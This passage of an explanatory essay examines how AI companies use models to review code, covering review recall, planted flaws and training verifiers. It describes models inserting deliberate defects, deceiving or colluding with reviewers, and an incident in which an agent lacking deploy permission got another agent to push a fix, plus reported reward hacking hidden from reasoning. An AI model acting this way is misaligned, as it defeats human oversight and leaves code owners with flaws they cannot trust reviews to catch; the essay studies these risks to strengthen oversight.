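According to Clinton, Anthropic's internal agent merges more than half of the company's code, while engineers set the direction and own the final approval. People evidently don't read every change, since the company sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Some code bases always require human approval. In others, agents can approve changes, and the company logs the reasons for every approval. A new AI reviewer starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, in which a person must approve its comments until people trust it.

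Clinton estimates that these automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These bugs were probably harder to catch than average because they had already escaped earlier checks.

At OpenAI, a model automatically reviews every pull request, and many engineers also run the reviewer before they submit one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Some projects also move so fast that people have difficulty checking the code themselves. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a product that Codex built from scratch in five months. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the agents wrote roughly a million lines, including documentation and tools, across about 1,500 pull requests.

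That is about 670 lines per pull request, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. McIntosh and colleagues classed reviews faster than 200 lines an hour as hasty. At that speed, reading one engineer's pull requests would take nearly 12 hours a day, so the engineers can't have read most of the code that carefully.

Google Cloud describes a team that avoids 12-hour waits between time zones by approving some pull requests on condition that they pass their tests. The team requires AI-generated tests, and each pull request comes with an AI-written guide to what it changes and what it might break. The guide is meant to help human reviewers focus, but it may steer them away from anything it omits, as a model's review did in the experiment with professional developers. An AI-generated test may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused a bug. More generally, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon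 Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't establish how many defects each arrangement misses.

### Flaws that someone intends

Studies of human code review mostly concern honest mistakes by people who wanted the code to work. Oversight of AI models also has to account for a model that adds a flaw on purpose, either because it has goals of its own or because someone has tampered with it. Clinton lists malicious changes from a compromised agent among the threats that Anthropic designs against.

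Average recall describes the protection against honest mistakes fairly well, because those mistakes occur whether or not the reviewer is good at finding them. But a writer that knows the reviewers could choose the kind of flaw they are worst at catching, so recall on the weakest class is then the measure that matters. In the earlier example with four classes of defect, a pair of reviewers from two model families missed 16% of defects on average but 32% in the worst class. The writer could also use its explanations to deceive the reviewers, which strengthens the case for withholding its assurances from them.

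A reviewer might also favour the writer and approve a flaw it has noticed. Planted defects measure whether a reviewer can find flaws, but not whether it will report them when it believes the review is real. Using a fresh session doesn't help, because another copy of the model would have the same inclination. A model from another developer seems less likely to favour the writer, though none of the review experiments tested this. Tests, static analysis and human audits are valuable partly because they don't depend on the reviewer's willingness to report flaws.

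Models' permissions matter as much as their judgement. The model that writes the code should not be able to choose its reviewers, change their instructions or weaken the tests. Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that had no permission to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, unprompted, to push a fix. A human review gate caught this. The agent may well have been trying to help, but Clinton concludes that limits should apply to what agents can access and do, not to what their instructions tell them.

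### When verdicts become a training signal

A company could reward a coding model during training whenever a reviewer approves its code. The model might learn to write better code, or it might learn which defects the reviewer overlooks.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of familiar bugs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. Before training, the writer makes 50 of each, and the reviewer misses 40 of the 100. Training then reduces the familiar bugs to 10 and leaves the unfamiliar ones unchanged. The code improves, since the reviewer now misses only 36 bugs, but the reviewer's recall falls from 60% to 40%. A test with the old mix of planted bugs would still measure recall at 60%. If training also raised the number of unfamiliar bugs to 70, the reviewer would miss 50 bugs, more than before training.

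Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), offers a useful analogy. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, rose by 26% in the model's solutions. Hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

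The training made evidence of hacking rarer but did not reduce the hacking itself. Review verdicts differ in that they concern the code itself, so some of the pressure would remove real defects. The analogy is closest when a reviewer responds to appearances, such as tidy structure or confident comments, which a writer can improve without fixing any defects.

Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping the verifier used in training separate from the reviewer that developers use, mainly because the two need different settings. A training verifier can tolerate false alarms and use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer has to keep developers' trust. The researchers also warn that a model may learn to write overly cautious or stylized code to satisfy the verifier. They watch for signs that the model has learned to game its own checks, but say there is no clean, direct way to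 measure this.

Separate settings may not be enough if both reviewers come from the same model, because a writer that learns which defects one reviewer misses has probably learned many that the other misses too. A company could keep one capable reviewer from another model family, and some tests, out of training and use them only for audits. If the audits start finding more defects in code that the training verifier approves, the writer is probably learning to satisfy the verifier rather than to write correct code.
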